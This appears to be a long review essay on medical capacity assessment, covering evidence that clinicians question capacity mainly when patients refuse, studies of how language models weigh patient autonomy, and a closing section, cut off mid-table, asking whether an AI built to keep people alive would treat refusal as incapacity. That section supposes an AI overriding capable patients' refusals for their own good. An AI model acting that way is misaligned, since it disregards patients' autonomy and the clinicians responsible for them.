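In *Medical decision-making capacity* (2014), Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues asked Swiss physicians what usually makes them question a patient's capacity. Of the 763 whose answers they analyzed, 43% named disagreement with their recommendation, 64% named a desperate patient who immediately consents to everything, and 82% named a decision the physician could not understand, such as a request for assisted suicide from someone with a treatable illness.

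If the physicians practise as they answered, a desperate patient who accepts everything is more likely to have their capacity questioned than one who simply disagrees. But only 22% of the physicians contacted replied, and physicians may describe their own practice too favourably. Most respondents usually judged capacity implicitly, during an ordinary consultation. Of those who assessed it explicitly, 61% rarely or never told the patient they were doing so. Patients may therefore not know that their right to refuse depends on their answers.

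Spencer, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Capacity in vacuo*, instead audited hospital records from the liaison psychiatry team at King's College Hospital in London, which sees patients in the emergency department and on general wards. In three separate months between 2011 and 2013, the team received 949 referrals and assessed the capacity of 72 patients. In the first of those months, 16 of the 21 patients assessed either had not agreed to what staff proposed or had no recorded choice. In the other two months, about half of the patients assessed had agreed.

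These figures are consistent with the view that refusal triggers assessment, but they cannot show how strong the effect is, because the audit has no comparable figures for patients who were not assessed. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a cohort study, also did not establish whether staff assess patients who refuse more often than patients who accept.

Some hospitals' standards treat refusal and agreement differently. *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry* (Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan, 2026) checked the records of 18 psychiatric inpatients to see whether staff had assessed capacity when a patient declined a physical examination, a heart tracing or blood tests. It included patients who accepted everything, but only for context. A ward could meet that standard without finding out whether the patients who agreed had understood what they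 were agreeing to. Capacity may rarely come up when patients cooperate. When Fassassi and colleagues asked family doctors in Switzerland whether their patients had capacity, many of the doctors were surprised and puzzled by the question.

Race may also affect whose capacity doctors question. In 2018 and 2019, doctors at one urban American hospital asked its psychiatrists for 181 capacity assessments. Black patients made up 18% of admissions but 43% of these requests, while White patients made up 53% of admissions and 28% of requests. Per admission, doctors were about four and a half times as likely to request an assessment for a Black patient as for a White one.

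The psychiatrists' findings did not differ significantly by race. The psychiatrists judged that 35 of the 75 Black patients referred (47%) and 27 of the 49 White patients (55%) lacked capacity. If doctors were referring Black patients on weaker grounds and the psychiatrists were accurate, a smaller share of the Black patients would be expected to lack capacity. The share was smaller, but the difference could be due to chance. Gandhi (2023), in a commentary in *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion*, warns that the study covered a single hospital and may have been too small to detect differences in the findings.

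The disparity in referrals is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers compared referrals with all admissions, so differences in illness, language or how often patients refused treatment could explain some of it. Whatever the cause, even a patient who passes the assessment has had to prove their capacity, which most patients never have to do.

### How much a refusal reveals

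Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients and 300 lack capacity, which is close to the proportion researchers have found on medical wards. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 20% of the patients who lack capacity refuse treatment, compared with 10% of the others.

| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Accept | 240 | 630 | 870 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

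In this hospital, incapable patients are twice as likely as capable ones to refuse, so a refusal raises the probability that a patient lacks capacity from 30% to 46%. That is a reason to look more closely, but 70 of the 130 patients who refuse have capacity, and an assessor who treated every refusal as proof of incapacity would be wrong about all 70. Incapable patients would have to refuse 21 times as often as capable ones for refusal alone to make incapacity 90% likely.

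Assessing only the patients who refuse would also miss 240 of the 300 who lack capacity. Doctors would treat these 240 based on invalid consent. Some of the patients would have refused the treatment when they were well, but nobody would think to ask their families.

### Does refusal change the finding?

In the London audit, assessors found that 26 of the 32 patients who agreed with the proposed plan had capacity (81%), compared with 10 of the 40 who did not agree (25%). After adjusting for the assessor's profession and the seriousness of the consequences, Spencer and colleagues found that the odds of being judged to lack capacity were 21.8 times as high for patients who did not agree. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 119.

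Assessors recorded that four of the 40 patients could not express a choice, which is itself a ground for incapacity. Excluding those four raises the proportion with capacity only to 28%. But more patients may have been unable to express a choice, because for 24 of the 36 judged incapable, the notes do not record whether the patient could communicate.

Spencer and colleagues thought the result suggested that clinicians were using an outcome test. They also said they had largely expected it, because wards usually asked for a second opinion when a patient with a possible mental disorder refused something important. The invented hospital shows how much this selection could explain. If its staff referred 54 of the 60 incapable patients who refused and only 18 of the 70 capable ones, assessors who made no mistakes would find that 75% of the referred patients lacked capacity. The London assessors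 found the same proportion among the patients who did not agree.

Researchers would need an independent measure of each patient's abilities to tell the two explanations apart, and the audit had none. In an earlier study that used the MacCAT-T, patients who refused treatment were also more likely to lack capacity, so some of the link is probably real. The London notes don't help much because 38 of the 72 records mention none of the abilities that the Mental Capacity Act requires assessors to consider. A reader of those records could not tell whether the patient had failed to understand her illness or had only refused treatment.

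Surveys provide more direct evidence that assessors' own views affect the standard they apply. The Swiss physicians considered a cancer patient with a 70% chance of lasting recovery with chemotherapy and only months to live without it. Thirty-two percent would require greater mental abilities if he refused chemotherapy than if he accepted it, while 67% would require the same. When the same patient asked for assisted suicide, 16% said they would have to be personally convinced that it was his best option before finding him capable, which would make their agreement a condition of his capacity.

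A further analysis of the Swiss survey related the physicians' standards to their personal values. Those who cared more about achievement, control of resources, their public image and not upsetting others were more likely to raise the standard for riskier choices. Those who cared more about pleasure, following rules, and equality and justice tended to keep the same standard. About a quarter of the respondents did not recognize that their values affected their assessments.

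Forensic psychiatrists, who specialize in legal questions, also favored different standards depending on their moral views. In 1997, 290 of them in the United States answered a survey about assessing terminally ill patients who ask for assisted suicide. Compared with respondents who thought assisted suicide was sometimes acceptable, those who thought it was never acceptable wanted a stricter standard of competence and more examiners, and were more likely to say that a mood disorder should automatically make a patient incompetent. These differences remained after the researchers excluded respondents who thought psychiatrists should not take part in such assessments. Overall, 58% would apply a status test to major depression, automatically finding any patient who had it incompetent.

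These psychiatrists were describing the rules they would want for assisted suicide, and a psychiatrist who opposes it might still assess a refusal of dialysis fairly. But about three-quarters of them had assessed a patient whose refusal of treatment would be fatal, so their opinions decide such cases. According to *Legal and Ethics Considerations in Capacity Evaluation for Medical Aid in Dying* (2024), the moral debate over assisted dying also led to early disagreement about whether anyone could effectively assess patients who request it, and that disagreement largely shaped later literature.

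### What staff want the answer to be

Kane and colleagues interviewed psychiatrists about their hardest cases, and the psychiatrists sometimes felt that the team asking for an assessment already wanted a particular answer. One team had looked after a chronically ill young man for years and had become almost like parents to him, since he had no mother. When he was making decisions about the end of his life, the psychiatrist suspected that the team hoped he lacked capacity, because then they could decide for him. The psychiatrist spent more effort helping the team accept his decisions and his death than assessing him.

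Staff may also want a patient to leave. One psychiatrist described angry, disruptive patients who were probably impaired by drugs or withdrawal, yet walked out of the hospital without anyone asking for a psychiatric opinion. Their refusal suited the staff, so the staff accepted it too easily. Judging capacity by agreement can therefore lead staff to wrongly conclude that a patient has capacity, as well as that a patient lacks it.

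Another psychiatrist explained how he approached people who had harmed themselves and were refusing emergency care. He first tried to understand the crisis and offer help. He assessed their capacity only if they still refused. This approach is humane and often works. But a patient too distressed to make a valid refusal is probably also too distressed to give valid consent ten minutes later. If her doctors doubt her capacity, they should treat her on the basis of her best interests and tell her what they are doing as she recovers.

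Doctors sometimes honor a refusal that they would override if they judged capacity by agreement. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* (Poppe, Elger and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 11 difficult cases that Swiss physicians had described in interviews. In one, a woman with mild dementia refused chemotherapy because it would make her hair fall out. She forgot the facts after each appointment but gave the same answer every time her doctor explained them again, and the doctor found that she had capacity. An assessor who wanted her to accept treatment could easily have called her reason trivial.

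In two other cases, doctors followed the refusal of a patient they believed lacked capacity. One was a woman with severe dementia and a malignant tumor who had said earlier that she did not want surgery, and her daughter urged the doctors to respect this. The other was a man with a gangrenous leg who had no family present and had left no earlier instructions. A psychiatrist found that he lacked capacity, but the doctors did not amputate, and he died. At the American hospital that referred so many Black patients, psychiatrists judged 95 patients incapable, and in 16 of those cases the treating team eventually followed a plan consistent with the patient's wishes.

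These cases show that a finding of incapacity does not always lead to forced treatment. They are weaker evidence of how doctors reach that finding. The case of the man with gangrene is troubling. If he lacked capacity, his refusal alone did not justify letting him die. His doctors also needed to consider what he would have wanted and how an amputation against his will would have affected him.

### Counting a refusal twice

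An assessor can count a patient's refusal against her twice, first as evidence that she lacks capacity and again as a reason to require a higher standard because refusing is dangerous. Each step may seem moderate, but together they can turn a finding of capacity into a finding of incapacity.

Take a patient in the invented hospital who passes the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which incapable patients pass 0.21 times as often as capable ones. If the assessor ignores her choice, she starts with a 30% chance of lacking capacity. After she passes, the odds that she lacks it are:

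(0.30 / 0.70) × 0.21 = 0.09

That gives her a 92% chance of having capacity. If the assessor counts her refusal as evidence, she starts at 46%, and the odds are:

(60 / 70) × 0.21 = 0.18

Her chance of having capacity is now 85%. Suppose the ordinary rule requires a chance above 50%, and the stricter rule for fatal refusals requires 90%.

| How the assessor uses the refusal | Chance that she has capacity | Chance required | Does her refusal stand? |
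|---|---|---|---|
| Only as evidence | 85% | 50% | Yes |
| Only to raise the standard | 92% | 90% | Yes |
| For both | 85% | 90% | No |

A supporter of the stricter rule could say that using both numbers is consistent if they are accurate, because her refusal makes incapacity somewhat more likely and her probable death is a separate reason to be more certain. But the 85% figure depends on a guess, because nobody knows how much more often incapable patients refuse. If capable and incapable patients were equally likely to refuse, the chance that she has capacity would be 92%, and her refusal would stand under the stricter rule.

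The clearer mistake is to raise the standard because the refusal seems suspicious. The assessor then uses the same suspicion twice, to judge the patient less likely to have capacity and to require stronger evidence that she has it. An assessor may use it a third time by marking her down for appreciation on the grounds that no sensible person would refuse. The interview is then no longer separate evidence, and it becomes harder to pass for reasons unrelated to her answers.

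More evidence can correct for an honest double use. If she passed a second, independent assessment, her chance of having capacity would rise from 85% to about 96%, which is high enough to meet the stricter rule. An assessor who wants 90% certainty should therefore arrange another assessment before overriding her refusal.

### What clinicians can do

Teaching clinicians the legal criteria did little to improve the recording of capacity assessments in a London liaison team. Spencer and colleagues met with the team's junior doctors and nurses, sent weekly emails and put up posters. Before the teaching, 2 of 21 assessments recorded all the statutory criteria. During the month of teaching, 6 of 27 did, and five months later, 2 of 24 did. The researchers suspected that the legal test did not match how clinicians thought about their patients.

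Hospitals could instead assess patients who consent as well as those who refuse. The Aid to Capacity Evaluation's published accuracy implies it identifies about 81% of incapable patients and wrongly flags about 10% of capable ones. In the invented hospital, using it on all 870 patients who accept treatment would identify about 194 of the 240 who lack capacity. It would also wrongly flag about 60 capable patients, who could lose control of decisions nobody had disputed. Giving all 870 patients the MacCAT-T would take at least 217 hours.

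Testing everyone is therefore impractical in routine care. A hospital could still assess everyone facing a few especially serious procedures, whatever they choose, plus a small random sample of other patients who consent. That would show whether its staff find incapacity only in patients who disagree with them. Psychiatric hospitals in England have had a similar standard. At the time of the London audit, the health care regulator recommended assessing every patient's capacity to consent on admission, including patients who came willingly.

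An assessor from outside the treating team has less reason to want a particular answer. Ms B's case supports this, because the independent psychiatrist who found her competent had no part in running the ward where she was being kept alive. But independent assessors still have their own values. Kelley and Zeckel were apparently associates, and neither seems to have been treating Candura's leg, yet they disagreed because one was more protective than the other.

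An assessor from outside the team can also miss information, since the Lausanne ward staff judged capacity best as a group. An outside assessor should ask the team what the patient has said and done before hearing which answer they hope for.

Assessors can also decline cases in which their own views are too strong. One psychiatrist in Kane and colleagues' study would not assess women seeking a late abortion and asked a colleague to do it, because he knew he might be tempted to use the assessment to save the baby. Others sought second opinions or discussed the case with people from different professions. Most of the American forensic psychiatrists wanted at least two examiners for assisted suicide, and 44% also wanted a judge to review the decision. A very ill patient, though, might not live long enough or have the strength for extra interviews and a review.

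The cheapest check is to ask whether the same answers would have passed if the patient had agreed. Kelley's three reasons for doubting Candura's competence show how it works:

- She would not discuss the operation with him. If she had agreed and declined to discuss it, her surgeons would probably have gone ahead.
- He thought refusing life-saving treatment was suicidal. This could never count against a patient who accepted.
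- Toxins from the gangrene might have affected her mind. This would cast equal doubt on her consent, but no evidence showed that it was more than a possibility.

Only the third reason concerns her ability to decide, and it was unproven. The check would therefore have given Kelley good grounds to reconsider.

It can also confirm a finding of incapacity. Suppose Mrs. Pickering, the invented patient with kidney failure, accepts dialysis but says that her kidneys are "only tired" and the machine will give them a rest until spring. She has the same false belief as when she refuses. An assessor who would find that she lacks capacity in one case should find the same in the other, even though her doctors would probably be happy to start dialysis on the basis of her consent.

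The check applies only to the patient's abilities, so an assessor may still want more evidence before honoring a fatal refusal. If an assessor finds a double standard, the check does not show which standard to change. The assessor could become consistent by making the test harder for everybody. But most ordinary adults should stay above the threshold, which is a reason to apply the easier standard whether the patient agrees or refuses.

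### Should anyone assess capacity at all?

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected functional tests in its *General comment No. 1* of 2014 and would consider these remedies inadequate. It wants countries to replace the tests with support, which can mean more time, a trusted person who explains the options, another way of communicating, or help with planning ahead.

The evidence about referrals and assessors' values partly supports the committee's charge of discrimination. If doctors question capacity more often in some groups than in others, and if the standard depends partly on the assessor's morals, a functional test can discriminate even when its wording is neutral. The Swiss doctors who followed the wishes of the woman with severe dementia came close to what the committee wants. They did not need to find that she had capacity, because her earlier statements,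 her present refusal and her daughter's account were all consistent.

The approach is harder to apply when a patient's own wishes conflict. The invented man with schizophrenia wants to live but refuses dialysis because he believes the machine will let the hospital control him. His supporters should try to win his trust, but if they fail, they have to choose between following his wish to live and his refusal of the machine. They could reasonably follow his wish to live because his refusal depends on a delusion. But they would then be judging how he reached his decision, which is what a functional test assesses. If they refuse to make any such judgment, he will die because of his delusion, even though he wants to live.

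Many of the committee's recommendations are compatible with keeping the test. Assessors can offer the patient support before they decide whether she has capacity, as the Mental Capacity Act already requires. If they find that she lacks it, they can give her wishes more weight than other people's idea of her interests. Both measures would reduce the harm of a false finding.

The philosophers Fogal and Schwan propose dropping the concept of capacity. Doctors who wanted to treat Mrs. Pickering against her will would then have to justify doing so by citing her abilities, the harm she faced, her values and what forced dialysis would do to her, rather than just writing "lacks capacity" in her notes. As with den Hartogh's proposal, colleagues could challenge each part of the argument.

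Buchanan and Brock's fear of abuse applies to this proposal too, because a capable patient's refusal would no longer be decisive. The evidence that doctors' values already affect their standards strengthens that fear, since doctors would do the weighing. The proposal would also replace one yes-or-no question with another, since someone must still decide whether to start the machine.

Candura's appeal shows how the concept of capacity can protect a patient who refuses treatment. Her daughter had to prove that Candura was incompetent, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed the trial judge because the evidence did not prove it. If the judges had been free to weigh her reasons against her life, they would have had to decide whether being a widow, tired of operations and afraid of a nursing home was reason enough to die.

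## How do current AI systems judge capacity and refusals?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether AI systems judge capacity more even-handedly than clinicians, whose own values may affect their findings. To test this, researchers would have to describe the same patient to an AI system twice, changing only whether she accepts or refuses treatment, and ask each time whether she has capacity. They have instead tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on related questions, such as who needs a guardian and which of two treatments a doctor should recommend. Most of this evidence is about what should happen to a patient rather than her abilities.

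### Who needs a guardian?

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent to one hospital. A board of specialists in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology had examined each person and recommended one of the measures in the Turkish Civil Code, or none. The researchers wrote a short anonymous summary of each file, leaving out the board's conclusion, and gave it to the models with the text of the law. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

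| Board's recommendation | People | ChatGPT-5.2 agreed | Gemini 3 Pro agreed | Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of age, disability or illness (Article 408) | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A legal adviser for certain transactions (Article 429) | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
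| Guardianship because of addiction or reckless spending (Article 406) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No measure | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| All | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

The differences in overall accuracy between the models could be due to chance, and their main error was the same. When the board recommended guardianship at the person's own request, the models usually chose full guardianship, which takes away far more of the person's freedom.

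Article 408 applies only if the person asks for a guardian, but the summaries given to the models left out whether the person had asked, because the court files did not consistently record it. A model that applied the law strictly therefore had no basis for choosing Article 408. Aydogan and colleagues think that this omission and the models' own weaknesses both contributed to the errors.

The omission probably doesn't fully explain the errors. Full guardianship requires a mental illness or deficiency, and 14 of these 27 people had no documented diagnosis. Each model was wrong about at least 19 of the 27, which must include at least six of those 14.

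The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. Recommending full guardianship for everyone would have matched the board 66% of the time. A rule based only on diagnosis could assign full guardianship to people with dementia or a moderate to severe intellectual disability, a legal adviser to people with a mild intellectual disability, and nothing to people without a diagnosis. That rule would have matched the board in 158 of the 187 cases it covers (84%). It is easy to write such a rule in hindsight, and the models may have considered each person's situation carefully, but the results would look much the same if they had applied a status test.

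Reading the models' explanations would not have caught most of the errors. Of the explanations that two forensic specialists scored, they judged 84% adequate. They flagged only four of the 702 answers for recommending full guardianship without clear justification or for neglecting less restrictive options. Yet the three models together missed the request-based measure 59 times.

Deciding whether someone needs a guardian is also different from deciding whether she may refuse treatment. A guardian can take over large parts of a person's life for years, while a refusal is a single decision. Rosaria Candura might have needed help with her bills and still have been able to refuse an amputation. The models' high agreement with the Turkish board is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge her refusal.

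### How much weight do models give to autonomy?

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a patient's wishes and other medical values. They built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the options are to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or let them leave. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered every case once.

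The researchers inferred each participant's values from these choices. They considered four: autonomy (following the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option scores +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it violates and 0 otherwise. For each value, Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. If p is the share of answers that choose the first option, the researchers look for the weights w that best fit this equation across all 50 cases:

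ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

A physician who consistently chooses the option that favors autonomy, even when it does worse on other values, gets a large w_A. The researchers then divide each of the four weights by 0.262, take the exponential, and rescale the results into percentages that add up to 100.

Autonomy received 43.7% from the physicians as a group but only 6.1% from GPT-5.2. This does not mean that GPT-5.2 sided with the patient in 6.1% of cases. Take an invented case in which honoring a refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while treating the patient does the reverse. Δ_A is then 2 and Δ_B is −2, so only the difference between those two weights matters, and it can be recovered from the percentages. For the physicians, the right-hand side of the equation is:

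2 × 0.262 × ln(43.7 / 28.6) = 0.22

That corresponds to honoring the refusal 56% of the time. For GPT-5.2 the same calculation gives −1.26, or 22%.

| Who decides | Autonomy | Beneficence | Predicted share of such refusals honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians as a group | 43.7% | 28.6% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 48% |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 47% |
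| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 22% |

Sonar Pro gives autonomy little weight but gives beneficence only slightly more, so its predicted choices in this case are close to the physicians'. A low percentage for autonomy therefore doesn't always mean a model would override a refusal for the patient's own good.

When all four values were combined, eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range. The other four, Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, differed from the physician group more than 95% of individual physicians did. On autonomy alone, all 12 models scored below the physicians as a group, and six scored below every individual physician. Individual physicians' autonomy scores ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%, but these figures are rough because each physician answered only once per case.

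The percentages also depend on how the researchers scored the options. Eight physicians later rescored all the cases without seeing the original scores. They agreed with each other 59% of the time and with the original scores 70% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. With the new scores, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so the finding that some models differ markedly from this panel is more reliable than any particular percentage.

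A model's values can also change between versions. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2 and the newest model in any of these studies. Its weight for autonomy was 12.0%, about double GPT-5.2's, and its values fell just inside the physicians' range. But its weight for beneficence was still 68.7%, so it would honor about 29% of refusals in the invented case.

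None of this shows that a model would find a refusing patient incapable. The physicians who reviewed the draft cases rejected some because the patient's capacity, or a relative's authority to decide, would have settled them. A model that gives autonomy little weight might accept that a patient has capacity and still recommend treating her. The law forbids doctors to treat a patient who has capacity and refuses, so anyone who wanted to follow the recommendation would first need a finding of incapacity.

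### One answer for every patient

A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the cases. The physicians disagreed far more, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them favored the same option. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The models' written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a reader might think a case was difficult for a model that would give the same recommendation almost every time.

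Suppose 1,000 patients make similar refusals, and 55% of physicians would honor them. If each patient sees a different physician, about 550 refusals will be honored, and some of the other 450 patients may find a second physician who disagrees with the first. If every hospital relies on the same model, hospitals may honor all 1,000 refusals or none of them.

A model that gives consistent answers will probably repeat its mistakes, so asking it again does not provide a second opinion. A different model might help more, since Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the models' values were less varied than the physicians'.

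Consistency also has advantages. A patient's right to refuse would no longer depend on who was on duty, and a hospital could test one model for bias more easily than it could test hundreds of physicians. But someone has to test the model before its values affect every patient.

### Do models act on what the patient wants?

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added a sentence about the patient's preferences to descriptions of a cancer case and a heart disease case. For example, the patient might say that quality of life matters more than length of life. Four models then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Basu divided the change in this rating by four, the largest change possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal.

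The models always acknowledged the patient's preferences, but the average change was only 0.13 to 0.27, depending on the model. Statements about risk produced the largest changes (0.31) and statements about autonomy the smallest (0.09).

These figures don't show that the models ignored patients. Nobody knows how much one sentence should change a recommendation, and a patient who wants to make her own decisions may want either more or less aggressive treatment. The study used only two cases, asked each question once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. But a model's acknowledgment of a preference is poor evidence that the preference affected its recommendation. When Basu had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering, its recommendations changed slightly less than they had without this step.

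Another experiment by Chandak and colleagues comes closest to varying only the patient's choice. They reversed the statements about values in their cases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, and reran three models. The recommendation flipped 23% of the time, compared with 3% when nothing had changed and less than 9% when the researchers had only reworded the statements.

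The models were therefore responding to the content of the statements, although most recommendations stayed the same. Some of the reversed statements concerned harm or fairness, so the 23% doesn't measure how often a model follows a patient's choice. More importantly, the researchers asked the models for recommendations, not findings about capacity. The experiment therefore could not detect a model that judged capacity by agreement, which would give different findings for patients with the same abilities.

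### How much do instructions matter?

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic tested an older generation of models on 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, each with a yes-or-no question. They compared the models' answers with the majority view of five physicians, then reworded the questions and instructions until they could not reduce the disagreements further.

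| Model | Matching answers before (of 44) | Kappa before | Matching answers after (of 44) | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 | 0.32 | 39 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 | 0.14 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 38 | 0.73 |

At first, agreement among the models (kappa 0.73) was almost as high as agreement among the physicians (0.77), but the models agreed poorly with the physicians. A hospital that used two of these models to check each other would have been falsely reassured.

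The improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same cases they used to measure the result. It shows that instructions can get a model to match answers physicians have already given, but the model might do worse on new cases. Seven of the cases were about refusing treatment and six about capacity to consent, but the researchers did not report results for either group.

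One of their cases also shows how the answer to a yes-or-no question can leave unclear whether the patient was judged to have capacity. A 79-year-old man with a history of heart attacks has chest pain and refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife called. He is distressed but knows who and where he is and what day it is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. A "yes" could mean that he lacks capacity, or that the crew should overrule him although he has it. The description omits what he understands about his pain and why he is refusing, so a careful assessor would want to talk to him first.

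General principles can also change how models discuss autonomy. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights on 400 clinical dilemmas. Each model answered under four conditions: with no ethical instructions, with the American Medical Association's principles, with the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and with a short prompt based on "first, do no harm". The other nine models then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on criteria including respect for autonomy.

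Compared with no instructions, the medical association's principles raised the autonomy score in all ten models, and the WHO guidance raised it in nine. The "do no harm" prompt lowered it in eight. Most changes were small. The average score was 1.64 without instructions, 1.73 with either the principles or the WHO guidance, and 1.58 with the "do no harm" prompt. However, the WHO guidance lowered the score of one small model, Llama-3-8B, from 1.52 to 1.26. A hospital would therefore have to test its instructions on the model it uses.

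The scores measure how the answers address consent, information and the patient's preferences. Yang and colleagues did not count how often a model would let a patient refuse. Models can mention a patient's wishes without changing their advice, so better scores may partly reflect better wording. The "do no harm" result is still a reason for caution, because a hospital might well add such an instruction believing it could only make a model safer.

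### AI as a check on human assessors

AI could also help clinicians assess capacity without making the finding itself. In *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) propose using it to sort patients into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity, so that clinicians know whom to assess more fully. It might also suggest whether a patient has a cognitive problem or has not been told enough, and propose questions to find out which. MacIntyre and colleagues argue that a tool would not need to be very accurate to be useful, because human assessors find these judgments so hard.

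They also see AI as a check on clinicians' bias. Before a psychiatrist sees a patient, a tool could review the request and warn that assessments in similar cases had rarely changed care, or that doctors had requested them more often for patients of some races than others. The psychiatrist could then ask the team whether the assessment was needed.

A screen might also make it practical to check capacity in patients who consent. Interviewing all of them would take too long, but software could read everyone's notes and pick out a few for an interview. The software would need good notes, however, and the capacity records in the London audit were often incomplete.

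Interviews would be a better source, but no published study appears to have had a model score a MacCAT-T interview. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*. Ten models read transcripts of three psychiatric interviews in which an actor played a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. They judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. A panel of three experts set the reference ratings, and 108 mostly early-career clinicians rated videos of the interviews.

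The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts on 72% of the items, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. The kinds of mistake each group made may matter more than this small difference. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that the experts thought nobody could judge from the interview, while GPT-5.1 more often marked items as impossible to assess. In a capacity assessment, that caution could protect a patient from an assessor who reads too much into an odd remark.

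But recognizing symptoms differs from judging decision-making abilities. GPT-5.1 also did worst on the schizophrenia interview, at 60%, and some patients with psychosis are among the hardest to assess for appreciation. The MacCAT-T's developers and later researchers have shown how to test assessors on recorded answers, and the same method could be used to test a model.

MacIntyre and colleagues have reservations about their own proposal because a model trained on biased findings may repeat or magnify the bias, and nobody can easily see how it reached its answer. They cite a study in which AI systems could tell a patient's race from medical images when experts often could not. So a clinician might not notice that race had affected a result.

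Later research supports this worry. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians and psychologists who decided how much support people with these disorders needed. Models and physicians granted support less often than psychologists did. They took "basic life needs" to mean mainly survival and self-care, while the psychologists gave more attention to communication and social life. A check based on the same assumptions as physicians' decisions will miss the errors those assumptions cause. The models also rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the human experts did, but these ratings were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

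There is no agreed sliding scale of capacity, so a model would apply to everybody whichever scale it had been given or had picked up in training. MacIntyre and colleagues therefore seem mistaken, in their 2023 article, to expect AI to apply such a scale more accurately than clinicians do.

They also ask whether patients would agree to an AI system's involvement and when a doctor may overrule it. Patients may welcome AI for reading scans but not for decisions about staying alive. If a tool proved more accurate than doctors, a doctor who overruled it might harm the patient, but if doctors always deferred to it, nobody would clearly be responsible for the finding. A hospital could avoid part of this problem by letting the tool's result prompt a fuller assessment but never count as a finding of incapacity. A named clinician would still have to talk to the patient and say which ability she lacked.

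## Would an AI meant to keep people alive come to treat refusal as incapacity?

Dr Kelley, the psychiatrist who thought Rosaria Candura incompetent, said he had spent his life trying to keep people alive. Developers could build a protective AI, one whose objective or training gives great weight to keeping people alive or keeping their options open, and it might come to judge capacity as Kelley did. No published study appears to have observed this. Researchers have proved parts of the argument in simplified mathematical models, but other parts are still guesses about how real systems would behave.

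### Counting what a person can still do

One possible objective for a protective AI is people's empowerment, a measure of how many outcomes a person can still bring about. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the most information that someone's actions can carry into what they later perceive. A person who can reliably bring about N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment, so eight outcomes give 3 bits and a single outcome gives none. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains that empowerment is also zero if the result is the same whatever the person does.

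A dead person can do nothing, so death reduces empowerment to zero. Salge and colleagues treat death and zero empowerment as equivalent, and note that an agent maximizing its own empowerment would therefore avoid death. An AI that maximized a patient's empowerment would try to prevent the patient's death for the same reason.

Suppose Mrs. Pickering, the invented patient who refuses dialysis, would live three more weeks without it. At home, she could bring about roughly 16 different outcomes in each of those weeks. With dialysis she would live through the year, but the treatment would tire her and take up three mornings a week, leaving her able to bring about eight outcomes a week. A simple AI might add up her weekly empowerment.

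| Choice | Outcomes open to her each week | Weekly empowerment | Weeks alive this year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dialysis | 16 | 4 bits | 3 | 12 |
| Dialysis | 8 | 3 bits | 52 | 156 |

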